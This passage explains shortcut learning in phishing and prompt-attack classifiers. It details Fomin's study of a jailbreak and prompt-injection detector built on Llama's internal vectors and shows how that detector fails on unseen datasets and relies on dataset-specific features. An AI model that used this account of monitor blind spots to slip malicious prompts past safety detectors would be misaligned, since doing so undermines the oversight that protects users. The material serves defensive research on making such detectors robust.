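Fomin (February 2026) ran a cross-dataset test and tried to find and remove the features responsible. The study used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. Two password datasets were so similar that Fomin merged them for testing, which left 17 datasets.

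The main detector is a logistic regression on the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, it uses the 4,096 numbers that the model's last layer computes at the end of the user's message. In cross-validation, Fomin divided the prompts into five parts and tested the detector on each part after training it on the other four. Every dataset was therefore in both training and testing. Fomin then repeated the test for several models with one whole dataset left out at a time:

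| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

These figures are ROC-AUCs, which measure how often the detector ranks a malicious prompt above a harmless one. With Llama's vectors, it misranked about 4 in 1,000 such pairs in cross-validation and 88 in 1,000 when the dataset was new to it. The AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the reported gap of 16.5.

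The loss in accuracy varied greatly between datasets. On Enron's emails, accuracy was 99.2% when the detector had trained on other Enron emails and 82.6% when it had not. The Enron emails in this collection are all harmless, so all the errors were false positives, and their rate rose from under 1% to about 17%. On one collection of mixed prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, but on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. These gaps are approximate because the comparisons use different samples from each dataset.

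Part of the fall in AUC may occur because the overall figure pools the scores of 17 separately trained detectors, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the left-out datasets. Differences in scale can't explain the whole fall, though, because AUC within a single left-out dataset was as low as 0.655.

A new dataset may also contain a kind of attack that the others lack. But results differed widely even between datasets of harmful requests. The detector caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. HarmBench's requests may be harder, but Fomin argues that format, style and structure also matter.

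The internal vectors contain enough information to identify a prompt's dataset. With the vectors that the main detector uses, the identity classifier mentioned earlier reached 89.1% accuracy, whereas always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. Its 96.6% accuracy came from a different representation of an earlier layer. Fomin also compared the main detector's weights with the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets. These directions accounted for 9.2% of the weights, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. The detector therefore uses some of the same information as the identity classifier, but the two could overlap simply because some datasets contain only attacks.

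### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out which information might be at fault, Fomin needed features that people can interpret. The numbers in a language model's internal vectors are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a vector as a combination of features from a much larger set, with only a few active at a time. The one for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for each word piece. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

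Fomin trained another logistic regression on these features. It was less accurate than the main detector, with a leave-one-dataset-out AUC of 0.838, but its weights are easier to examine. In one example, the detector gave a score of 0.896 to a prompt with instructions to play an unrestricted AI and explain dangerous chemistry. The largest contribution, 15.9, came from a feature for toxic roleplay. The third largest, 10.8, came from a feature for non-English or encoded text, although the prompt was in plain English.

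The ten largest contributions add up to about 60, but a score of 0.896 corresponds to a logit of only 2.2, so the bias and the features outside the top ten must have contributed about −58. A list of the largest contributions to a verdict can therefore omit nearly all the evidence against it.

Fomin's retention measure tests whether a feature's weight depends on a single dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j after training on all datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight after training without dataset i. The retention is the smallest ratio of the two:

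rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.3 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. Its retention is 0.3/2.0, or 0.15, so most of its weight depends on the third dataset. A negative retention means that leaving out some dataset reverses the feature's direction.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama detector were shortcuts by this definition. Eight of them were active about as often in harmless prompts as in malicious ones, so they look suspicious even without the retention test. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often in malicious prompts, so they would have looked like real signs of an attack in a simple comparison of the classes. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was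 missing.

The share of features counted as shortcuts depends heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.3, 14% of the top 50 features are shortcuts, and with 0.7, 56% are. At the original cutoff, shortcuts made up 43% of the top 200 features, and 44% of the top 50 in a Gemma detector.

Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is an artefact. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in the output of software tools, a feature that correctly detects such attacks will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Conversely, an artefact can have high retention if several datasets share it. A feature that detects Enron's mail would keep most of its weight if the training data contained two versions of Enron and the test left out only one.

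Fomin also adjusted explanations by multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out had much lower retention than their replacements, which the formula more or less guarantees. Nobody has yet tested whether people find the new lists more useful.

### Why removing 14 features changed almost nothing

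If the 14 features caused the poor results on new datasets, removing them should change those results. When Fomin removed them, the average AUC on left-out datasets that contain both classes fell by only 0.1 points, from 0.867 to 0.866. Results on single datasets changed more, with one improving by 2.8 points and another losing 2.4. Fomin attributes the stable average to other features that made up for the missing ones, and does not claim that the 14 shortcuts cause the poor results. The test used the detector with interpretable features, so it is only indirect evidence about the main detector, whose AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912.

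A classifier can rely entirely on artefacts and still barely change when it loses one. In the earlier invented example, a stamp, a footer and fixed line breaks each appeared in 90% of the phishing and 1% of the ham. Suppose a classifier uses only these marks, and developers delete them from the data one by one, retraining each time:

| Marks left in the data | Accuracy on mail from the same sources |
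|---|---|
| Three | 98.6% |
| Two | 98.5% |
| One | 94.5% |
| None | 50.0% |

Deleting the first mark, the stamp, lowers the classifier's performance by 0.1 percentage points, although the classifier has learned nothing about phishing. A developer who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the classifier does not rely on the stamp, and would probably make the same mistake about the footer and the line breaks after testing each separately. A small change after a deletion can therefore mean either that the feature was unimportant or that other features carry the same information.

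Redundancy can hide an artefact even without retraining. Suppose a network adds 4.5 to the logit if an email has at least one of the three marks. Deleting the stamp from an email with all three doesn't change the logit. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem with decision trees, where removing one word at a time often had no effect on the prediction. Shapley values work better because they are also calculated using versions of the email in which the other marks are already missing, so each mark would get a third of the 4.5.

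A positive result from a controlled minimal pair is therefore much stronger evidence than a negative one. If inserting "EXTERNAL" raises the logit and inserting the control word does not, the classifier responds to the stamp. If deleting the stamp changes nothing, developers must delete the other suspected marks along with it before drawing a conclusion.

For a detector like Fomin's, this would mean removing larger and larger groups of suspect features until a newly trained classifier can no longer tell which dataset an example came from, then testing the detector again on a dataset left out of training. Removing random groups of features with similar total weight would serve as the control. The result might still be ambiguous, because removing the information that identifies a dataset may also remove real signs of an attack.

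If developers know what the marks are, they can instead build a test that swaps them between the classes, adding the stamp, footer and line breaks to every harmless email and removing them from every phishing email. The classifier in the table would then get every email wrong, whichever of the marks it had learned to use.

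## What removes a shortcut, and how well do the remedies hold?

If a classifier gets every email wrong when developers swap the stamp, footer and line breaks, they have to change its training data, change how it learns from that data, or build a detector that checks different evidence. Setting a new threshold or recalibrating the scores is not enough, because neither changes which features the classifier relies on.

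### Breaking the link in the data

Masking replaces suspected marks of a message's source, such as company names, dates and hostnames, with neutral words like "NAME" and "DATE". Software has to mask both classes, and every new message once the classifier is in use. Otherwise the replacements can become artefacts themselves, as SpamAssassin's placeholder hostnames may have. The evidence for masking is mixed. Removing suspect header words helped the newsgroup classifier on web pages, but removing three suspect word categories from an email detector did not improve its average ranking of mail from unseen sources. Masking also covers only the marks somebody has noticed, and one remaining mark can be enough for a shortcut, as the example with three marks showed.

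Taking both classes from the same source and period also removes shortcuts based on marks that nobody has noticed. If the same mailboxes supply phishing and ham in the same months and proportions, every mark of a mailbox is equally common in both classes, and its log-odds term is ln 1, or zero. However, enough phishing is hard to find. If 1 email in 100 is phishing, developers must search about 500,000 emails to find 5,000 examples. The same-source score will probably also be lower, as Arp and colleagues found with Android malware, because the classifier loses an easy clue.

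Adding training sources is easier, but it doesn't always help. Pooling five email collections gave linear models steadier results on the sixth, yet DistilBERT did worse on two unseen collections after training on seven datasets than after training on TREC alone. Fomin found the same inconsistency with prompts. The detector was 71.1% accurate on harmful requests from an unseen dataset when its training data included another dataset of such requests, and 44.6% accurate otherwise. But on LLMail, a dataset of emails with hidden instructions, accuracy was 9.9 points higher when the training data left out two other datasets of hidden instructions. A new source may therefore reduce accuracy even if it contains the same general kind of attack. If all its examples belong to one class, the classifier can also learn to predict that class by recognising the source.

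### Changing the threat and keeping the rest

A counterfactual example is a training message edited just enough to change its correct label. For instance, an editor could change "verify your password" to "verify the delivery address" and leave the rest of a phishing email alone. Developers remove the threat and keep the suspected artefact, which is the reverse of what they did in the minimal pairs used for testing.

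In the invented training set, 4,500 of the 5,000 phishing emails have the stamp, and so do 50 of the 5,000 ham emails. Suppose editors add a ham version of every phishing email and a phishing version of every ham email, leaving the stamps unchanged. Each class then has 10,000 emails, of which 4,550 are stamped, so the stamp's term falls from 4.500 to zero. If they add only the ham versions of the phishing emails, the term falls to 0.68.

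Kaushik and colleagues popularised this approach in 2020 by having people edit film reviews to reverse their verdict. Wang and Culotta instead identified words likely to cause the label and used them to create examples with the opposite label. According to Shire and Kim, the resulting classifiers held up on new data where a standard classifier got much worse.

However, the editing can leave new patterns in the text, such as phrasing typical of the language model that writes the new versions. The paired emails in NEST-Phish may have this problem.

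### Adding harmless examples that resemble attacks

Developers can also add only harmless messages to the training data, choosing ones with the features that cause false alarms. This takes less work than editing both classes, and it reduced false alarms in Li and Liu's guard, though only in a test on prompts much like the added ones.

Shire and Kim tested whether the improvement carries over to other text. They wrote 419 harmless prompts about security and related subjects, added them to the 27,093 training prompts, and retrained both neural detectors with the same settings. The added prompts did not overlap with the test data. The table gives averages over five runs:

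| Measure | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written stress prompts flagged | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Public stress prompts flagged | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1 on familiar prompts | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1 on medical, legal, financial and code prompts | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

DeBERTa now flagged almost none of the prompts that resembled the new examples, but it flagged prompts from public collections about as often as before. DistilBERT improved somewhat on the public prompts, but its results varied so much between runs that the improvement could be due to chance. A developer who tested only on prompts like the new examples would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

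Shire and Kim repeated the experiment with 100, 200, 300 and 419 added prompts. Larger sets did not consistently lower the false-alarm rate on public prompts. This is good evidence that writing a few hundred more prompts in the same style would not reliably help, but it doesn't show what several thousand varied ones would do. Shire and Kim also did not test added examples that matched the public prompts.

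The results for each public collection suggest that matching could help. Before the retraining, DeBERTa flagged 37% of the stress prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, 18% of those from OpenAssistant and 5% of those from Dolly. The original training data contained reworded harmless prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly, but none from LMSYS. However, the LMSYS prompts may be harder for other reasons, and the Dolly figure rests on only 68 prompts, so matching still needs to be tested directly. The best additions to a deployed detector's training data are probably harmless messages from its own traffic, including those it has wrongly flagged.

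### Protecting the worst-off group

If developers can't collect better data, they can change how much each example counts in training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). Developers divide the training examples into groups, usually one for each combination of label and suspected artefact. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

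min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, n_g is the number of examples in group g, and the sum runs over the examples in that group. The stamp gives four groups. The table compares the best rule that uses both features with the best rule that uses only the request for login details:

| Group | Emails | Loss, stamp and request | Loss, request only |
|---|---|---|---|
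| Phishing with stamp | 4,500 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Phishing without stamp | 500 | 1.64 | 0.53 |
| Ham with stamp | 50 | 3.83 | 0.46 |
| Ham without stamp | 4,950 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| All emails | 10,000 | 0.145 | 0.498 |

Standard training favors the first rule because its average loss is lower. Group DRO instead minimizes the highest loss in any group, which is 3.83 under the first rule and 0.53 under the second, so it produces a rule close to the second. As a result, 50 stamped ham emails can outweigh thousands of others.

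Group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss, works only if the model can't memorise the exceptions. A large network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with standard training by fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are linked to the label "contradiction". When trained to convergence, BERT was 65.7% accurate on the worst group with standard training and 66.4% with group DRO. When they stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with standard training and 77.7% with group DRO, while average accuracy was 82.8% and 81.4% respectively. A stronger penalty on large weights had a similar benefit for image networks but not for BERT.

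Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for new messages. People can label only the artefacts they already suspect. Software can easily record whether an email has a stamp, but labelling thousands of emails as formal or informal takes much more work.

### Training twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a first model's mistakes instead of labelling the training set. They train that model briefly, so that it learns the easy rule but doesn't memorise the exceptions. They then train a second model on the same data, with each example the first model got wrong included λ times.

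Suppose the first model has learned only that stamped emails are phishing. Its 550 mistakes are the 500 phishing emails without a stamp and the 50 ham emails with one. With λ at 30, the second training set has 19,500 phishing emails, 23.1% of them stamped, and 6,450 ham emails, 23.3% of them stamped, so the stamp is almost useless for telling them apart. But with λ at 99, the stamp would appear in 8% of the phishing emails and 50% of the ham, and the second model would learn that stamped emails are harmless.

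Developers therefore need a small validation set with group labels to choose λ and the length of the first training run. Liu and colleagues found these labels essential. Developers also need to correct the new balance of classes, which raises the starting logit from 0 to 1.1 in the example.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two image tasks and two text tasks, one of which was detecting toxic comments. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 16.2 points on average, which closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. Overall accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

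The first model is the method's weak point. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that its mistakes no longer identify the right examples if it overfits the training data, and a model that memorises everything makes no mistakes at all. Wrongly labelled emails cause the opposite problem, because a good first model will disagree with their labels and the method will then copy them 30 times along with the real exceptions. The method is therefore a risky choice for a collection like Chataut, whose labels are in doubt.

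### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned the real signs of phishing and merely given them too little weight. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, keeps everything the network has learned except its last layer. That layer computes

z = w · h + b

where h is the network's internal vector for a message. Developers leave the calculation of h unchanged and fit new values of w and b by logistic regression on a small dataset in which the spurious correlation does not hold. For the stamp, they could use 50 emails from each of the four groups. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) stresses that this dataset must be balanced across groups, so developers need group labels for a few hundred emails instead of thousands.

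The method gave some of the best results of its time on standard benchmarks, and it took only minutes on one graphics processor, even for large image networks. But it can't recover information that h doesn't contain. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They selected features from all the layers instead, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. This still can't help if an easy artefact kept the network from learning the real feature, as in the experiments on simplicity bias.

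For a text detector, pretraining makes h more likely to contain the real signs, but balanced data still matters. Fomin's detector was also a logistic regression on the unchanged vectors of a language model. It lost a good deal of accuracy on new datasets, either because its training data was not balanced in this way or because the new attacks were different.

### Seven fixes that barely helped

Fomin tried seven ways to improve that detector's accuracy on datasets left out of training. Six used Llama 3.1 8B, and the last used Gemma 3 27B:

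| Fix | How it works | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Learns features from which a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by dataset size | Gives each dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Milder weighting by size | Divides by the square root of the size | −0.5 |
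| Weighting by attack category | Gives each category the same total weight | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Gives harmless and malicious prompts equal weight | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Removing features | Sets 22 suspected shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Fomin compares these changes with a gap of 8.4 points between cross-validation and unseen datasets. The comparison is rough because that gap is in ROC-AUC for Llama, while the changes appear to be in accuracy and the best one came from Gemma. But the accuracy gap exceeded 16 points on four of the six datasets for which Fomin measured it, so a gain of 0.7 is still small. Fomin also seems to have chosen the 22 features using a detector trained on all the datasets, including those later used for testing, which could slightly inflate even this gain.

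Subspace projection gives the best clue to why the fixes failed. If the columns of a matrix U are the 16 directions, the method replaces each prompt's vector x with

x′ = x − UUᵀx

Removing the directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which hides attacks in the output of software tools. Removing 16 random directions changed average accuracy by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify a dataset therefore also contain information that the detector needs. Fomin concludes that the signals that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that indicate danger, although the experiment doesn't prove that this overlap causes the gap.

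Some overlap between a prompt's class and its source is unavoidable, because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class. Even a perfect detector therefore reveals something about a prompt's source, and adversarial training penalises its features for doing so. Reweighting can't solve the problem either, because changing AdvBench's weight doesn't add harmless prompts written in its style.

Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but limited, and found no settings for adversarial training that both improved accuracy and gave stable results between runs. Its effect was +13 points on BIPIA but −9 on the password dataset Mosscap. Fomin did not test group DRO, Just Train Twice or retraining on balanced data, so these methods could still help here, as they have on other tasks. But group DRO would face the same obstacle if its groups were combinations of dataset and label, because many of those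 groups would be empty.

### Checking the sender's claim

A different approach is to stop asking whether a message resembles past phishing. Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *PiMRef*, check something that an impersonator usually has to do, which is to claim an identity and ask the reader to act. Their detector works in three steps:

1. A language model marks the words that name the supposed sender and the words that tell the reader to do something.
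2. A second model matches the name to a list of organisations and their official email domains, allowing for misspellings such as "payppall".
3. The detector flags the email if it asks for an action and the sender's domain doesn't belong to any claimed organisation.

When a sender claims to be a colleague, the detector checks whether the sender and recipient share a domain. The initial list had 3,650 organisations and 4,536 domains, and an AI agent searches the web to extend it. The word "EXTERNAL" can't raise an email's score, because the detector never learns which words are common in phishing.

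Liu and colleagues trained PiMRef's first step and two older detectors, HelpHed and D-Fence, on Enron ham and early Nazario phishing, a pairing in which the source gives away the label. They then tested all three on other mail:

| Test | PiMRef | HelpHed | D-Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless emails flagged | 1.2% | 14.6% | 97.1% |
| Nazario phishing from 2015–2023 caught | 91.2% | 91.5% | 82.7% |
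| Other phishing from 2023–2024 caught | 93.1% | 86.3% | 99.2% |
| Personalised phishing by a language model caught | 86.4% | 96.3% | 0% |
| Phishing in a university's spam feed caught | 80.5% | 62.5% | 79.5% |

D-Fence relied heavily on the number of "Received" headers, which mail servers add as they pass a message along. This number depends on how an organisation routes its mail, which may be why D-Fence flagged nearly all the harmless emails. HelpHed caught more personalised phishing than the other detectors, but after the researchers had a language model rearrange 500 of those emails, HelpHed caught only 1.6% of them, while PiMRef still caught 81%. The paper's abstract gives PiMRef's false-positive rate as 0.81%, but PiMRef raised 25 false alarms in 2,103 emails in the test, which is 1.2%.

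In a small field test on three researchers' mail, 90% of PiMRef's alerts were correct. But Liu and colleagues had sent 87 of the 93 phishing emails as simulations. The figures imply ten false alarms, so without the simulations, 6 of 16 alerts (38%) would have been correct.

Most false alarms come from organisations that send mail through another company. PiMRef flagged 250 of 90,155 older harmless emails, including a genuine newsletter from the US tax authority that a mailing service had sent. Ten senders caused 216 of these alarms, so a list of exceptions could remove most of them.

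PiMRef can't detect phishing sent from a hijacked mailbox, because the name and domain match. It also misses emails that claim no clear identity or that hint at an action without asking for it. It leaves forged sender addresses to other checks, which mail servers must enforce. An invented company can also be a problem, since it has no official domain to compare with the sender's. In the synthetic phishing from *E-PhishGen*, only 2,529 of 8,308 emails impersonated real organisations, and PiMRef's 84% recall was measured only on those. If it missed all the others, it would have caught about a quarter of the total.

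### Comparing the parts of a message

An attacker can easily rewrite an email's text, but an email that sends people to a fake login page still has to link to the attacker's website. *PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this constraint in a detector that extracts 40 types of item from an email, such as the sender's domain, brand names, link addresses and urgent phrases. The detector measures how similar the items are to one another, for instance whether the brand in the text appears in the sender's domain, which gives 40 × 40, or 1,600, features. A search procedure selects the useful features, and a linear classifier combines them.

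PhishSigma++, a phishing detector, reached an F1 of 0.968 on 29,142 emails. When its developers padded phishing emails until 80% of the text came from harmless mail, its F1 fell only to 0.958, while that of SpamBayes, an older word-based filter, fell from 0.967 to 0.024. The comparison favored PhishSigma++, because they refitted it on the padded emails and didn't refit SpamBayes. But a naive Bayes model that they also refitted still fell from 0.869 to 0.496, so refitting alone doesn't explain PhishSigma++'s small drop.

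Shang and colleagues did not test the detector on a source left out of training. This is a serious omission because only one of their sources, SpamAssassin, supplied both harmless and malicious emails. All 11,419 Enron emails are harmless, and all 12,711 emails from the two phishing collections are malicious. A rule that assigned each email the more common label in its source would be right 93.6% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the detector. On SpamAssassin alone, the detector was right about 83% of the time, compared with 63% for always answering "harmless". The detector has therefore learned more than how to identify the source, but its overall score greatly overstates how much.

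The relations also contributed less than the method's name suggests. A version that only counted the types of item had an F1 of 0.937, and adding relations raised it by 0.03. Some of those items come from headers that identify mail software and routing, much like the header count that misled D-Fence. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may overstate performance on new sources, and that an attacker could evade the detector by adapting links or headers.

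The table compares the remedies:

| Remedy | Information needed | Measured gain | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | A list of suspected marks | 57% to 69% accuracy on new web pages; none on average in one email study | Misses unnoticed marks |
| One source and period | Both classes from the same mailboxes | Removes an inflated score; no measured gain on new mail | Phishing is rare in any one mailbox |
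| More sources | New labelled collections | 45% to 71% accuracy on harmful requests | Cost 9.9 points on LLMail |
| Counterfactual examples | Edited messages with new labels | Better results on new data, reported by Wang and Culotta | Editing can leave new marks |
| Hard harmless examples | Harmless messages that resemble attacks | False alarms on similar prompts fell from 48% to about 0–1% | Little or no change on public prompts |
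| Group DRO | Group labels for all training data | 66.0% to 77.7% on MultiNLI's worst group | Fails if the model memorises the exceptions |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels for a small validation set | 16.2 points on the worst group, over four tasks | Copies labelling errors; fails if the first model overfits |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced dataset | Among the best benchmark results of 2022 | Can't use features the network has discarded |
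| PiMRef | Official domains of organisations | Caught 80–93% of newer phishing in three tests | Misses hijacked accounts and unclear identities |
| PhishSigma++ | Full headers, links and labelled mail | F1 of 0.958 after heavy padding | Untested on an unseen source |
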